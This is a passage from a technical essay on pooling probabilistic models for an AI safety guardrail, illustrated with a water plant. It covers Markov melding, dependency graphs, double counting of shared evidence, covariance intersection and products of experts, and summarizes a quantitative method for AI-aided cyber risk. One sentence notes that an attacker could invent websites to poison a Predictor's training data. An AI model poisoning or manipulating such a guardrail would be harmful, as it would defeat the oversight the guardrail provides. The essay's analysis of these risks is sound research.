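| Geometric pooling, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.056 | Blocks |
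| Multiplying the two at full strength | 0.14 | 0.030 | Allows |

The last option produces a lower figure than either model. It is also the easiest to compute, because the models' own probabilities for S cancel out of the formula, so nobody has to estimate them. Goudie and colleagues call it arguably the least intuitive choice and recommend it only if the result represents what is known about S. That warning matters for a guardrail because the easiest option to compute is also the most permissive.

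The plant could avoid the choice by measuring the network load just before installing. The harm probability is then 0.18 if the network is overloaded and 0.005 if it is normal, whatever the pooling rule.

Often nobody can measure the shared quantity, and melding was designed for such cases. Each model brings its own data, and the analyst pools only the priors for the shared quantity. Goudie and colleagues applied this to the 2010–11 influenza season in England. One model used weekly counts of patients in intensive care with suspected A/H1N1 influenza, and another summarized separate evidence on total admissions. The shared quantity was the number of confirmed admissions during the study period, for adults and for children. Joining the models gave notably more precise estimates than the intensive-care model alone, especially for children. The pooling rule hardly mattered for adults, because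 the intensive-care data outweighed the prior, but the weights in geometric pooling changed the upper end of the range for children. The upper end matters most to a guardrail that deals with rare accidents, which will usually have even less data than this.

Goudie and colleagues advise against melding when the models strongly conflict. An analyst who finds overload figures of 0.20 and 0.40 should first check whether "overloaded" means the same thing to the vendor as it does in the shift logs.

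Models can also form a chain. For example, the operations model might share network load with the software model and staffing levels with a model of the emergency response. Manderson and Goudie (2021), in *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding*, extended the method to such cases. The pooled prior then has to cover load and staffing jointly, because the operations model may relate them. Computation becomes the main obstacle as chains grow. Liu and Goudie (2026), in *Chained Markov melding using divide and conquer sequential Monte Carlo*, report that earlier algorithms are fragile and scale poorly. Their algorithm samples from the models separately and merges the results in stages. They demonstrate it on an artificial chain of 11 models. They also criticize the common shortcut of feeding one model's best estimate into the next as though it were certain, which makes the final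 range too narrow.

### Pooling whole networks

Two engineering teams might each build a joined model of the whole plant. The analyst then has competing models again, but each has an internal structure worth keeping. A *Bayesian network* represents such a structure as a diagram, with arrows into each variable from the variables that directly influence it. A table gives the variable's probability for every combination of values those influences can take. Missing arrows represent independence and keep the tables small. If both teams draw the same diagram, the pooled distribution ought to fit it too.

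In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (1999) prove that no pooling rule that meets three reasonable conditions can preserve every independence between basic events that all the models share. The rule must keep any distribution on which all the models agree, must not simply copy one model, and must base each outcome's pooled probability, before rescaling, only on the models' probabilities for that outcome.

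Linear pooling can make two events dependent even when every model treats them as independent. Geometric pooling does better, preserving a diagram in which one cause has two effects, as when network load influences both F and M. But it generally fails to preserve a diagram in which two causes share an effect, as F and M share H.

Suppose both teams treat F and M as independent, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, so both give a missed fault a probability of 0.02. One team gives a missed fault a 0.90 chance of making the water unsafe, and the other gives it a 0.10 chance. Geometric pooling with equal weights lowers the probability of a missed fault to 0.012, whereas the pooled probabilities of F and M would give 0.018 if the two were still independent. Faults and missed alarms are now negatively correlated in the pooled model, only because the teams disagree about what happens afterwards.

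Geometric pooling does preserve a weaker kind of structure, called a *Markov network*, in which the links have no direction. To convert a Bayesian network into one, the analyst links any two variables that share an effect and then drops the arrowheads. Pennock and Wellman build a pooled network by converting each team's diagram this way, keeping every link that appears in any of them, and converting the result back to a Bayesian network. At the plant, this adds a link between F and M, the link that a joined model is most likely to lack. The method requires larger tables, which can grow exponentially.

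Pooling the teams' tables one at a time makes the answer depend on the direction of the arrows. In one of Pennock and Wellman's examples, two agents have fixed beliefs about two events. Averaging their tables puts the probability of both events occurring at 0.300 if the arrow runs from the first event to the second, and at 0.333 if it runs the other way. Pennock and Wellman prove that the only rules without this problem either copy one model or can change a distribution even when all the models agree on it.

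A guardrail mainly needs the probability of H, so with linear pooling it can query each team's network separately and average the answers. This avoids building a pooled network, which would generally need a link between every pair of variables.

### Probabilistic dependency graphs

None of these methods can include the incident-records model's direct estimate of H, because a Bayesian network allows only one table per variable, just as LawZero's causal models allow only one equation. Richardson and Halpern (2021), in *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, remove this restriction. They attach probabilities to the arrows instead of the variables, and any number of arrows can point to the same variable, even if their probabilities conflict. Joining two graphs means putting all their arrows in one diagram. The analyst can undo this by deleting an arrow, whereas a repair or a Bayesian update overwrites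 the original figures.

Richardson and Halpern illustrate the advantage with a traveler who thinks guns are probably illegal in a district and "floomps" are probably legal. The traveler then learns that "floomp" is probably another word for gun. No joint distribution fits all these beliefs. The sensible response is to look up the law rather than adjust the numbers right away, which would hide the conflict.

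Each arrow from X to Y carries a conditional distribution p(Y | X) and two weights. The weight β expresses confidence in the numbers, and α expresses confidence that Y depends on X in the way the arrow shows. A score then measures how badly a candidate joint distribution P fits the graph:

Score(P) = Σ β × D(P(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | X)) + γ × [Σ α × Ent(Y | X) − Ent(P)].

The sums run over the arrows. D is the relative entropy between P's conditional distribution and the arrow's, averaged over the values of X, so the first part is zero when P matches every arrow. Ent is entropy under P, and the second part favors distributions with few correlations beyond those in the diagram. The number γ sets the importance of the diagram relative to the figures.

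The lowest score that any distribution achieves is the graph's *degree of inconsistency*. With γ at zero, this score is zero exactly when all the claims can be true together. To select a single distribution, Richardson and Halpern let γ shrink toward zero, so that the diagram only matters for choosing among the distributions that best fit the figures. They prove that this always selects exactly one distribution. If the graph comes from a Bayesian network, that distribution is the network's own.

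For the plant, the graph has one arrow for each of the three original figures and one for the definition of harm, which the analyst treats as certain. With equal weights on the three figures, the selected distribution sets P(F) and P(H) to 0.143 and leaves P(M) at 0.20. This is the repair that matches the logarithmic score, and it has the same flaw, since it implies that operators never catch a fault. But the graph still contains the original 0.10 and 0.20. Its degree of inconsistency, using natural logarithms, is 0.020. If the incident records had given 0.12 instead, it would be 0.001, so a serious conflict gets a higher value than a trivial one. The degree of inconsistency has no natural threshold, because doubling all the β weights doubles it.

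The β weights can also reflect how much data lies behind each claim, much as a weighted repair does.

Agreement between two sources does not inflate a dependency graph's result. In one of Richardson and Halpern's examples, two sources each give an event a probability of 0.7, and the selected distribution also gives it 0.7. A *factor graph*, an older kind of model that multiplies all its components together, gives 0.85. For the disputed network load, a dependency graph containing both overload figures, 0.20 and 0.40, selects 0.29, the same as melding with equal geometric weights. A factor graph gives 0.14, and the resulting harm probability of 0.030 passes the guardrail.

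The selected distribution can understate the risk when the claims are consistent but incomplete. Without the incident records, the software and operations figures allow any P(H) from 0 to 0.10, and all those distributions match the arrows perfectly. The tie-breaker then selects the one in which F and M are independent, with P(H) = 0.02. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson, Halpern and De Sa, 2023) proves more generally that when two graphs are joined, the selected distribution makes the variables of one independent of the variables of the other, given the variables they share. The same independence assumption understated the risk from the failing switch. A guardrail should therefore use the whole set of distributions that fit the graph, which Richardson and Halpern also define, and not only the selected one.

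Richardson and colleagues also worked out how much computation it takes to get answers from a graph with discrete variables. Calculating the degree of inconsistency is in general even harder than checking whether all the claims can be true. The computation is manageable if the graph has a low *treewidth*, meaning it is close to being a tree. The time then grows at most with roughly the fourth power of the number of variables. For yes-or-no variables, each extra unit of treewidth multiplies this bound by 16. Models that share only a few variables with their neighbors tend to form graphs of low treewidth, while a world model in which everything affects everything else does not.

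In tests on random graphs with up to 10 variables, the method was much more accurate than two standard optimizers and faster on the smaller graphs, but it used more memory. If the graph is a Bayesian network, the usual algorithm for such networks is much faster than this method and at least as accurate.

Guardrail proposals already draw on this work. Bengio and colleagues, who include Richardson, write that training the Predictor should be "driven by the removal of epistemic inconsistencies", and cite Richardson's later work for this idea. In 2022, Richardson showed that many of the standard losses used to train neural networks measure the inconsistency of a suitable dependency graph. Reducing inconsistency is therefore close to what ordinary training already does. It does not ensure that the result is true, as the repaired figure of 0.143 shows. A network that resolves the plant's conflict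 during training may also leave no record that the vendor's tests and the incident reports disagreed.

### Estimating a pathway to harm

In December 2025 the research organization SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues), which joins estimates of this kind for risks from AI itself. Its main application is cyberattacks aided by a language model. The method multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It then breaks the probability of success into steps, such as gaining access to a system and deploying malicious code.

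Experts first estimate each quantity for attackers without AI, using historical rates and case studies. They then estimate how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model make the estimates in the roles of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

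A Bayesian network joins the steps. Where an attack needs every step, the network multiplies their probabilities, each of which is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Where any one of several paths is enough, it calculates

P(success) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ).

A computer simulation then repeatedly draws values for all the quantities to turn the experts' ranges into a range for the total. Each draw takes every value from the same expert, which keeps that expert's high estimates together, so the result is an average of whole models. Averaging the premises separately would lose the connection between each expert's estimates, as it did when it gave the plant a harm probability of 0.045 instead of 0.065.

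Murray and colleagues tested whether the simulated experts were consistent, using two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, on which some language models' scores were already known. If both benchmarks measure the same ability, a model's score on either should lead to about the same estimate of how much the model helps attackers. The estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, or 5.73 percent in relative terms, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the estimator is internally consistent.

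Passing the test is weak evidence of accuracy, since an estimator that was wrong by the same amount on both benchmarks would also pass. Small differences can also build up along a pathway. If an attack has 10 steps that each succeed with probability 0.80, the whole attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Raising each step's probability by 3.6 percentage points brings that to about 17 percent. The simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two human groups. In a separate check of human judgment, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities they gave a cybersecurity expert to review, and the expert objected to all three.

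The joined model still assumes independence in several places. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose an attack is equally likely to be hard, with 10 attempts a year and a 1 percent success rate, or easy, with 100 attempts a year and a 10 percent success rate. The expected number of successes is about 5 a year, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives about 3. When there are alternative paths, assuming independence can instead overstate the risk. Two paths that each work 10 percent of the time give a 19 percent chance that at least one works if they are independent, but only 10 percent if both depend entirely on the same skill.

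The network also includes no allowance for paths to harm that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues note that the ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the method probably underestimates the total when rare, very large losses dominate. They recommend modeling those losses separately.

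## Evidence that several models share

Murray and colleagues' five simulated experts all came from one language model, so they share any errors from its training. Five estimates from such a panel provide less evidence than five from people with separate sources. The water plant has the same problem if two of its models use the same incident file.

### Counting evidence twice

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence E is its probability if harm (H) follows, divided by its probability if no harm follows: L(E) = P(E | H) / P(E | not H). For two pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives

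posterior odds = prior odds × L(E₁) × L(E₂ | E₁).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of E₂ for someone who already knows E₁. Double counting means using L(E₂) instead. The two ratios are equal if E₁ and E₂ are independent both when harm follows and when it doesn't. If E₂ is the same file as E₁, L(E₂ | E₁) is 1, and E₂ should not change the odds any further.

If the prior is 0.01 and two models each report a 0.20 probability of harm, multiplicative pooling gives 0.86. This is right if their evidence is independent, but if both models used the same incident file, the right answer is 0.20. Both values exceed the plant's limit of 0.05, so the update is blocked either way. The mistake would change the decision if both models reported 0.03 from the same file, because pooling would give 0.09 and block an update that the correct value of 0.03 would allow.

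Double counting can also make an action look safer than it is. Suppose two models each lower the probability of harm from about 0.01 to 0.001, cutting the odds about tenfold. Treating these reductions as independent and multiplying them gives 0.0001, but if both models relied on the same file, the evidence supports only 0.001. If the owner had set a limit of 0.0005 for poisoning a city's water, the guardrail would then allow an update it should have blocked. Reassuring evidence is also easy to duplicate, since several models may cite the same clean test report from a vendor.

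The reported probabilities alone don't show whether the models share evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which someone draws a coin from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see the drawn coin land heads once, and each puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. The combined probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips.

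Another of their examples shows that multiplying can be wrong even when the models have separate information. Suppose one model of the water plant has data only on whether the pump controller is old, and another has data only on whether the night shift is on. The two conditions are unrelated, and each holds half the time.

| | Harm probability, case 1 | Harm probability, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller, night shift | 0.35 | 0.20 |
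| Old controller, day shift | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| New controller, night shift | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| New controller, day shift | 0.15 | 0 |

In both cases, each model gives 0.20 when its own condition holds and 0.10 when it doesn't. When an old controller meets a night shift, both models give 0.20, but the correct probability is 0.35 in case 1 and 0.20 in case 2. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.26 in both. The analyst can't distinguish the cases from the models' past reports, and needs records of whether harm occurred when both conditions held.

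### Finding the overlap

Models can share evidence by several routes, and each leaves different traces.

| Route | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior | Both models start from the vendor's published fault rate | Run each model without plant data and compare the starting figures |
| Common data | Both models use one incident file | Compare their lists of records, or rerun both without the file and see whether both estimates move |
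| Copied assumption | Both models take operators' response time from one textbook | Trace every fixed number to its origin |
| Training on another model's output | A new software model learns from fault labels that an older model produced | Check who or what labeled the training data, and look for the older model's characteristic mistakes |

If nobody can inspect the models, the analyst can compare their past errors. Shared wrong answers, especially unusual ones, are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, because two accurate models will often agree anyway. This test needs cases with known outcomes, which a plant has for routine faults but not for disasters. Models that err independently on routine faults may still share an assumption about disasters.

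### Dividing out a known overlap

An analyst who knows exactly what the models share can remove the extra copies. Lubold and Taylor (2019), in *Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs*, give the ideal rule for n models with a common body of evidence C:

P(s) = c × P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s) / P_C(s)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is multiplicative pooling with the prior replaced by P_C, the distribution based only on the prior and the shared evidence. Suppose the incident file alone would raise the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.10, and each model's private evidence would separately raise it from 0.10 to 0.20. The combined odds are then (1/4 × 1/4) / (1/9), or 9 to 16, which is a probability of 0.36.

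The rule requires running a model on the shared file alone and assumes that the models' private evidence is independent given the outcome. With many sources, shared evidence becomes hard to track because each pair may have different evidence in common. In a sensor network, a report can even return to its sender through neighboring sensors. Lubold and Taylor note that tracking the correlations among all the sensors quickly becomes impractical as the network grows.

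### Using a known correlation

Sometimes the analyst can't list the shared evidence but knows how strongly the models' errors move together. The statistician Robert Winkler proposed a model for this case in 1981. It treats the experts' errors as jointly normal with a known covariance, an assumption that Koliander and colleagues find in most of the early supra-Bayesian work. Robert Clemen and Winkler showed in 1985 how little a large panel may be worth. If n experts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, they are worth

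k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two.

The same k applies to harm probabilities if each model's evidence behaves like a normally distributed reading, with the same spread and correlation whether or not harm follows. The combined log-odds are then the prior log-odds plus k times the models' average shift from the prior. The results below use a prior of 0.01.

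| Correlation | k for two models | Two reports of 0.20 | Two reports of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.42 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

When two models differ in accuracy and their errors are correlated, the best combination of their estimates can be lower or higher than both. Suppose two models estimate the peak pressure in a pipe at 10 and 11 bar, with standard errors of 1 and 2 bar. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the best combination is 10.1 bar. At 0.5, it is exactly 10, and the less accurate model gets no weight. At 0.8, it is 9.7, which is below both estimates. Shared errors affect the less accurate model more, so when its estimate is higher, both are probably too high.

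That reasoning is sound, but it depends on knowing the correlation, and few plants have a good estimate of it. With 12 past cases, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. A guardrail that relied on the negative weight implied by a correlation of 0.8 could move its estimate in the wrong direction.

### Fusion with unknown overlap

Robotics engineers often have to combine estimates without knowing the correlation at all. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann presented a method for this in 1997, called *covariance intersection*. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances V₁ and V₂, and a weight w between 0 and 1, it gives

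1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂,

x = V × (w × x₁/V₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/V₂).

For several quantities at once, the variances become covariance matrices. The engineer usually chooses w to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates the loss of precision with two estimates of variance 1. Treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. For a single quantity, covariance intersection never improves on the more precise estimate. With several quantities, it can improve on both models overall when each is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one model estimates pressure with variance 1 and chlorine with variance 4, the other does the reverse, and each model's pressure and chlorine errors are uncorrelated. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance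 of 1.6 for each quantity, compared with 0.8 under independence.

In this field, a fused estimate is *conservative* if its stated variance is at least as large as the true variance of its error, for every quantity and every weighted sum of quantities. Covariance intersection guarantees this whatever the correlation, if the input estimates are themselves unbiased and conservative. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, prove that no other conservative and unbiased linear rule gives a smaller uncertainty, measured by the determinant or trace of the covariance matrix. Their proof covers two estimates of different parts of a system, which is what partial theories provide. If one model covers only pressure and the other only chlorine, each with variance 1, equal-weight covariance intersection gives each quantity a stated variance of 2, to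 allow for every possible correlation between the two errors.

Unbiased inputs matter a great deal at the water plant. If both models rely on records that omit half the incidents, both estimates are too low, and no margin added for correlation corrects that.

*State Estimation* (2026) criticizes the method as pessimistic because it treats all the data as completely correlated and can't exploit independent information. An engineer who knows part of the dependence can do better with split covariance intersection, which separates each error into a part that may be shared and a part that is known to be independent. For example, two estimates of variance 1 combine to a variance of 0.75 if each part of their errors has variance 0.5. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) generalizes this approach. The engineer defines the set of covariances that could be true and looks for the best bound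 that holds for all of them.

Geometric pooling generalizes covariance intersection from normal distributions to other distributions. Every model's distribution contains the shared evidence and the weights sum to one, so the shared evidence counts exactly once. Evidence that only one model has counts at less than full strength.

Lubold and Taylor asked whether this makes the result conservative in general. Their strict definition takes the smallest region that holds a given percentage of the probability, such as 99.9 percent, and requires the pooled region to contain the ideal one at every percentage. No rule can guarantee this when the shared evidence is unknown, because the regions shrink toward the distribution's peak as the percentage falls, and the location of the ideal peak depends on what the models share. Both linear and geometric pooling meet a weaker definition, which requires containment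 only above some percentage. In one of their examples, with two normal distributions whose peaks differ, containment holds only above about two thirds of the probability.

The weaker guarantee assumes continuous quantities with no upper or lower limit. It ensures that the pool gives sufficiently extreme values at least as much probability as it should, but doesn't specify how extreme they must be. This helps somewhat if harm means a pressure far beyond the pipe's rating. The guarantee doesn't apply if harm is a yes-or-no event, because such an event has no extreme values. Geometric pooling of two reports of 0.20 gives 0.20 even if the correct probability is 0.86, so a result that engineers call conservative can still understate the risk.

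### When averages are too timid

Averaging causes the same error when forecasters hold different evidence. A forecast is *calibrated* if events with a forecast of 0.8 happen 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is not consistent with any set of information about the outcome, even if each forecast is. This is because a calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, and averaging preserves the typical covariance but reduces the variance. Some of the differences between forecasts cancel, so the average varies too little for the information it contains.

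The usual correction, called *extremizing*, moves the average toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a version that takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raises it to a power. On 69 geopolitical questions, with more than 1,300 forecasters, it beat several widely used methods, including the plain average. The best-fitting powers ranged from about 1.16 to 3.92. This range matters for a guardrail because, depending on the power used, a pooled probability of 0.20 becomes anything from 0.17 to 0.004.

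How far to extremize an average forecast, meaning push it toward 0 or 1, depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää and colleagues model the evidence as a pool of many small pieces for and against an event. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees only part of the pool. Suppose two forecasters each see 30 percent of it and both arrive at 0.80. The combined forecast is 0.80 if they saw the same evidence, 0.89 if half of each forecaster's evidence was shared, and 0.99 if none was. Satopää and colleagues also prove that when forecasters have unequal amounts of information, slightly extremizing an average taken on a scale called the probit is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. They recommend extremizing more for large, diverse and expert groups and less for groups that collaborate.

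A guardrail should not copy this method directly, because the method assumes a prior of 0.50. If two reports of 0.20 share no evidence, it combines them into 0.013, whereas a prior of 0.01 would give 0.86. For rare harms, the adjustment should move the estimate away from the prior instead of away from 0.50, as the factor k does. Extremizing also assumes that every forecast is calibrated. If the models are rival theories and only one is right, their disagreement comes from error, and making the average more extreme can increase that error.

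### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists deal with shared ancestry routinely, because many climate models borrow code from one another. In 2017, Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed giving model i a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)),

where the sum runs over all the other models j. Dᵢ is the distance between the model's output and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of two models. The constants σ_D and σ_S determine how quickly the effect of distance fades. A model gains weight by matching the observations and loses it by resembling other models.

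Suppose three models match the observations equally well. Two of them are near copies that predict 5 °C of warming, and the third predicts 3 °C. The plain average is 4.3 °C. The formula gives each copy half the weight of the third model, so the weighted average is 4.0 °C.

Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied the method in 2020 to 33 models from CMIP6, an international comparison project. Under a high-emissions scenario, the models' unweighted average warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100 was 4.1 °C. Weighting lowered this to 3.7 °C, with a likely range of 3.1 to 4.6 °C, 13 percent narrower than the unweighted range. The average fell mainly because several models that projected high warming had matched past observations poorly; the adjustment for shared ancestry mattered less.

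The formula measures ancestry by comparing outputs, so it would penalize two independent models that produce similar results because both are right. Setting σ_S using models known to share code reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anyone applying the method to a guardrail would also have to be careful with the performance weights, because a model that predicts routine operations badly may be the only one that represents a rare accident.

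### Recording claims as acts

Internet text has too many sources for anyone to trace by hand. LawZero addresses this with *contextualization*, the practice behind its flat-Earth example. Bengio and colleagues allow only two kinds of record in the Predictor's training data. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a source made a statement, along with the venue and date. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a record of Ptolemy writing that the Sun revolves around the Earth is true, although his claim is false.

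The truth of the claim then becomes a separate, unobserved variable. When a record shows that someone asserted X, the system must include "X is true" as one possible explanation. Other explanations, such as copying or a motive to deceive, can compete with it.

An example shows how this could prevent double counting. Suppose ten websites say that the vendor's update is faulty, and the prior probability of a fault is 0.01. A site that judges for itself says this with probability 0.6 if the update is faulty and 0.2 if it is not. The probability of a fault is then 0.998 if all ten sites judged independently, but 0.03 if nine copied the tenth. A Predictor that at first considered copying and independence equally likely would also arrive at 0.03, because ten identical statements are far more likely if the sites copied than if they judged independently. If it gave copying a prior of only 1 in 1,000,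 it would arrive at 0.25, and if it never considered copying, 0.998.

Contextualization therefore makes the correction possible, but the Predictor still has to infer who copied whom, because a record's source, venue and date aren't enough to determine that. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. They also assume that, with enough data, the best explanations will usually include facts about the world, because one fact can explain many people's statements more briefly than a separate account of each. That argument is weaker for a rumor, because one original post can explain the statements just as briefly.

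Labeling a record as factual doesn't make it independent. A thousand readings from a miscalibrated chlorine meter are all direct measurements, but they share the same error, so the Predictor needs a causal model that includes the meter. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the data to manipulate the Predictor. An attacker who invented ten unrelated-looking websites to endorse a faulty update would violate that assumption, and the paper's argument would then offer no protection.

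## Products of experts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can avoid double counting without tracing any evidence. They train several models together, so that the product of the models has to match the data even if no single model does. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, calls such a system a *product of experts*, an expert being any one of the component models. With experts P₁ to Pₙ, the probability of an outcome s is

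P(s) = P₁(s) × … × Pₙ(s) / Z,

where the *normalizing constant* Z is the sum of the same product over every possible outcome.

### Training the experts together

A product can be much more precise than any of its experts. Suppose the water plant sorts its pressure and chlorine readings into 10 levels each, which makes 100 combinations. One expert puts all its probability on a single pressure level and spreads it evenly over the chlorine levels, so 10 combinations get a probability of 0.10 each. Another puts all its probability on a single chlorine level and spreads it evenly over the pressure levels. Their product gives a probability of 1 to the one combination that fits both, while an average gives no combination more than 0.10. Hinton applies the same idea to language. One expert could ensure that tenses agree and another that adjectives come in the usual order. Each can waste probability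 on many bad sentences, as long as the others waste theirs on different ones.

The difficulty is computing Z. A 16-by-16 image whose pixels are only black or white has about 10⁷⁷ possible versions, far too many to add up, and training has to account for how Z changes with the experts' parameters. Hinton's shortcut, *contrastive divergence*, replaces the sum with a comparison. For each training example d, the experts infer the values of their hidden variables and then jointly generate a reconstruction, d′. Training changes a parameter θ of expert m in proportion to

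∂ log Pₘ(d)/∂θ − ∂ log Pₘ(d′)/∂θ,

which makes the real example more probable and the reconstruction less so. The rule leaves out a term that is hard to compute, but in Hinton's simulations of 100,000 small networks an update almost always helped anyway.

Joint training corrects for overlap automatically. Suppose two experts learn from the same file, in which 10 percent of updates are faulty. Trained separately, each learns a probability of 0.10, and their normalized product is 0.012. Joint training instead adjusts the experts until the product is 0.10. Both can then settle at 0.25, which is odds of 1 to 3, because multiplying those odds together gives 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.10. However, 0.25 is no longer an estimate of anything, and the experts work only as a set. An engineer who removed one or added another would have to train them again.

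Contrastive divergence also does little to constrain the probability of events far from the data, because it compares each example with a nearby reconstruction. Hinton acknowledges that the product could accidentally give high probability to distant regions that contain no data. In one experiment, Hinton fitted 15 experts to clusters of points on a grid with one cluster missing, and the product generated points in the gap. A product trained on night-shift incidents and on old-controller incidents would likewise give a probability for incidents involving both, even if the records contained none. That may be a sensible extrapolation, but it would not have been tested against any data.

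### Combining experts trained apart

A guardrail's partial models usually come from different teams, and fitting their product would require records of harm that are missing. Hinton considered training experts separately and then raising their distributions to fractional powers, but only as a starting point for joint training. The product was then far more likely to get stuck in a poor solution than when the experts started with random, vague distributions.

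Much of the research on separately trained experts uses *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process predicts a quantity as a normal distribution, which is narrow near the training data and widens to match the prior farther away. Training time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so about 10,000 points is the practical limit. Researchers therefore split larger data sets among many experts and combine their predictions.

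Multiplying normal distributions adds up their *precisions*, which are the reciprocals of the variances. Tresp (2000), in *A Bayesian Committee Machine*, also divides by the prior, once for every expert but one, which makes the method multiplicative pooling under another name. Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion of Gaussian Process Predictions*, instead raise each prediction to a power that depends on the input. The power is the drop in entropy from the expert's prior to its prediction, so an expert with no data near the input has a power of zero. The robust committee machine, which Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, introduced, uses both repairs:

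1/σ² = Σ βᵢ/σᵢ² + (1 − Σ βᵢ)/σ₀², with βᵢ = ½ log(σ₀²/σᵢ²).

Here σᵢ² is expert i's variance, σ₀² is the prior variance and βᵢ is the power.

Suppose four experts predict how many bar the pressure in a pipe will rise above normal, and a rise of more than 3 bar is dangerous. The prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An expert with useful data has a variance of 0.5, and an expert with no useful data repeats the prior. The generalized product in this comparison raises each expert's distribution to the power of one quarter, which is the version that Deisenroth and Ng tested.

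| Rule | Variance if all four have useful data | Variance if none has | Chance of a dangerous rise if none has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 in a billion |
| Generalized product | 0.50 | 1 | 1 in 740 |
| Committee machine | 0.20 | 1 | 1 in 740 |
| Robust committee machine | 0.42 | 1 | 1 in 740 |

If the experts' data are independent given the pressure, the correct variance in the first column is 0.20, and only the committee machine gives it. The last column matters more for a guardrail. With four experts that have no relevant data, the plain product lowers the probability of a dangerous rise by a factor of more than a million, only because there are four of them.

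Each repair has its own weakness. If the powers in the generalized product don't add up to one, they can all go to zero away from the data, and the variance then grows without limit. Cao and Fleet rescale them to prevent this. The committee machine returns to the prior far from the data, but its predictions can be wrong at points in between. When four experts with almost no data each predict a rise of 0.1 bar, it predicts nearly 0.4 bar, because it treats the four weak predictions as separate evidence. The robust machine shrinks such predictions, but it also shrinks good ones. Given a single expert with a variance of 0.5, it returns a variance of 0.74, even though there is nothing to combine.

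Three comparisons show how much the choice of rule can matter. The scores below are logarithmic losses, which are higher when a method gives lower probability to what happened, so lower scores are better. Scores in different columns are not comparable.

| Rule | SARCOS robot data, 44,484 points | Flight delays, 5 million points | Electricity data, 1.8 million points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 205.3 | 17.7 | 1,040.3 |
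| Generalized product | −1.4 | 8.7 | 24.9 |
| Committee machine | | 19.5 | 51.1 |
| Robust committee machine | | 8.8 | 85.7 |
| Corrected robust machine | | | −1.3 |

The robot results come from Cao and Fleet, who gave 512 experts 256 points each, and the flight results from Deisenroth and Ng, who used 32,768 experts. The electricity results come from Liu, Cai and colleagues' *Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression* (2018), where the robust machine's central predictions were nearly as accurate as the corrected machine's, with a standardized squared error of 0.0027 against 0.0024. The robust machine's loss was much worse because its stated uncertainty was far too small. That error would be serious in a guardrail, because the probability of a rare accident depends on the tails of the distribution.

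Liu and colleagues prove that this overconfidence becomes extreme as the data and the number of experts grow together. The variance from the plain product and from both committee machines shrinks to zero, even though real measurements stay noisy. The generalized product with equal powers converges to the right answer if each expert gets a random share of the data. If each expert gets its own region instead, the variance stays too large, because most experts are far from any given input.

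Their correction trains one expert on a random sample of all the data and adds that sample to every other expert's data. The combination rule then divides by the sample expert's prediction instead of the prior. This divides out known shared evidence, and it works here because the engineers created the overlap themselves. The plant's models are a harder case in every respect, because the Gaussian experts all predict the same quantity with the same kind of model and differ only in their data.

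### Vetoes and contradictions

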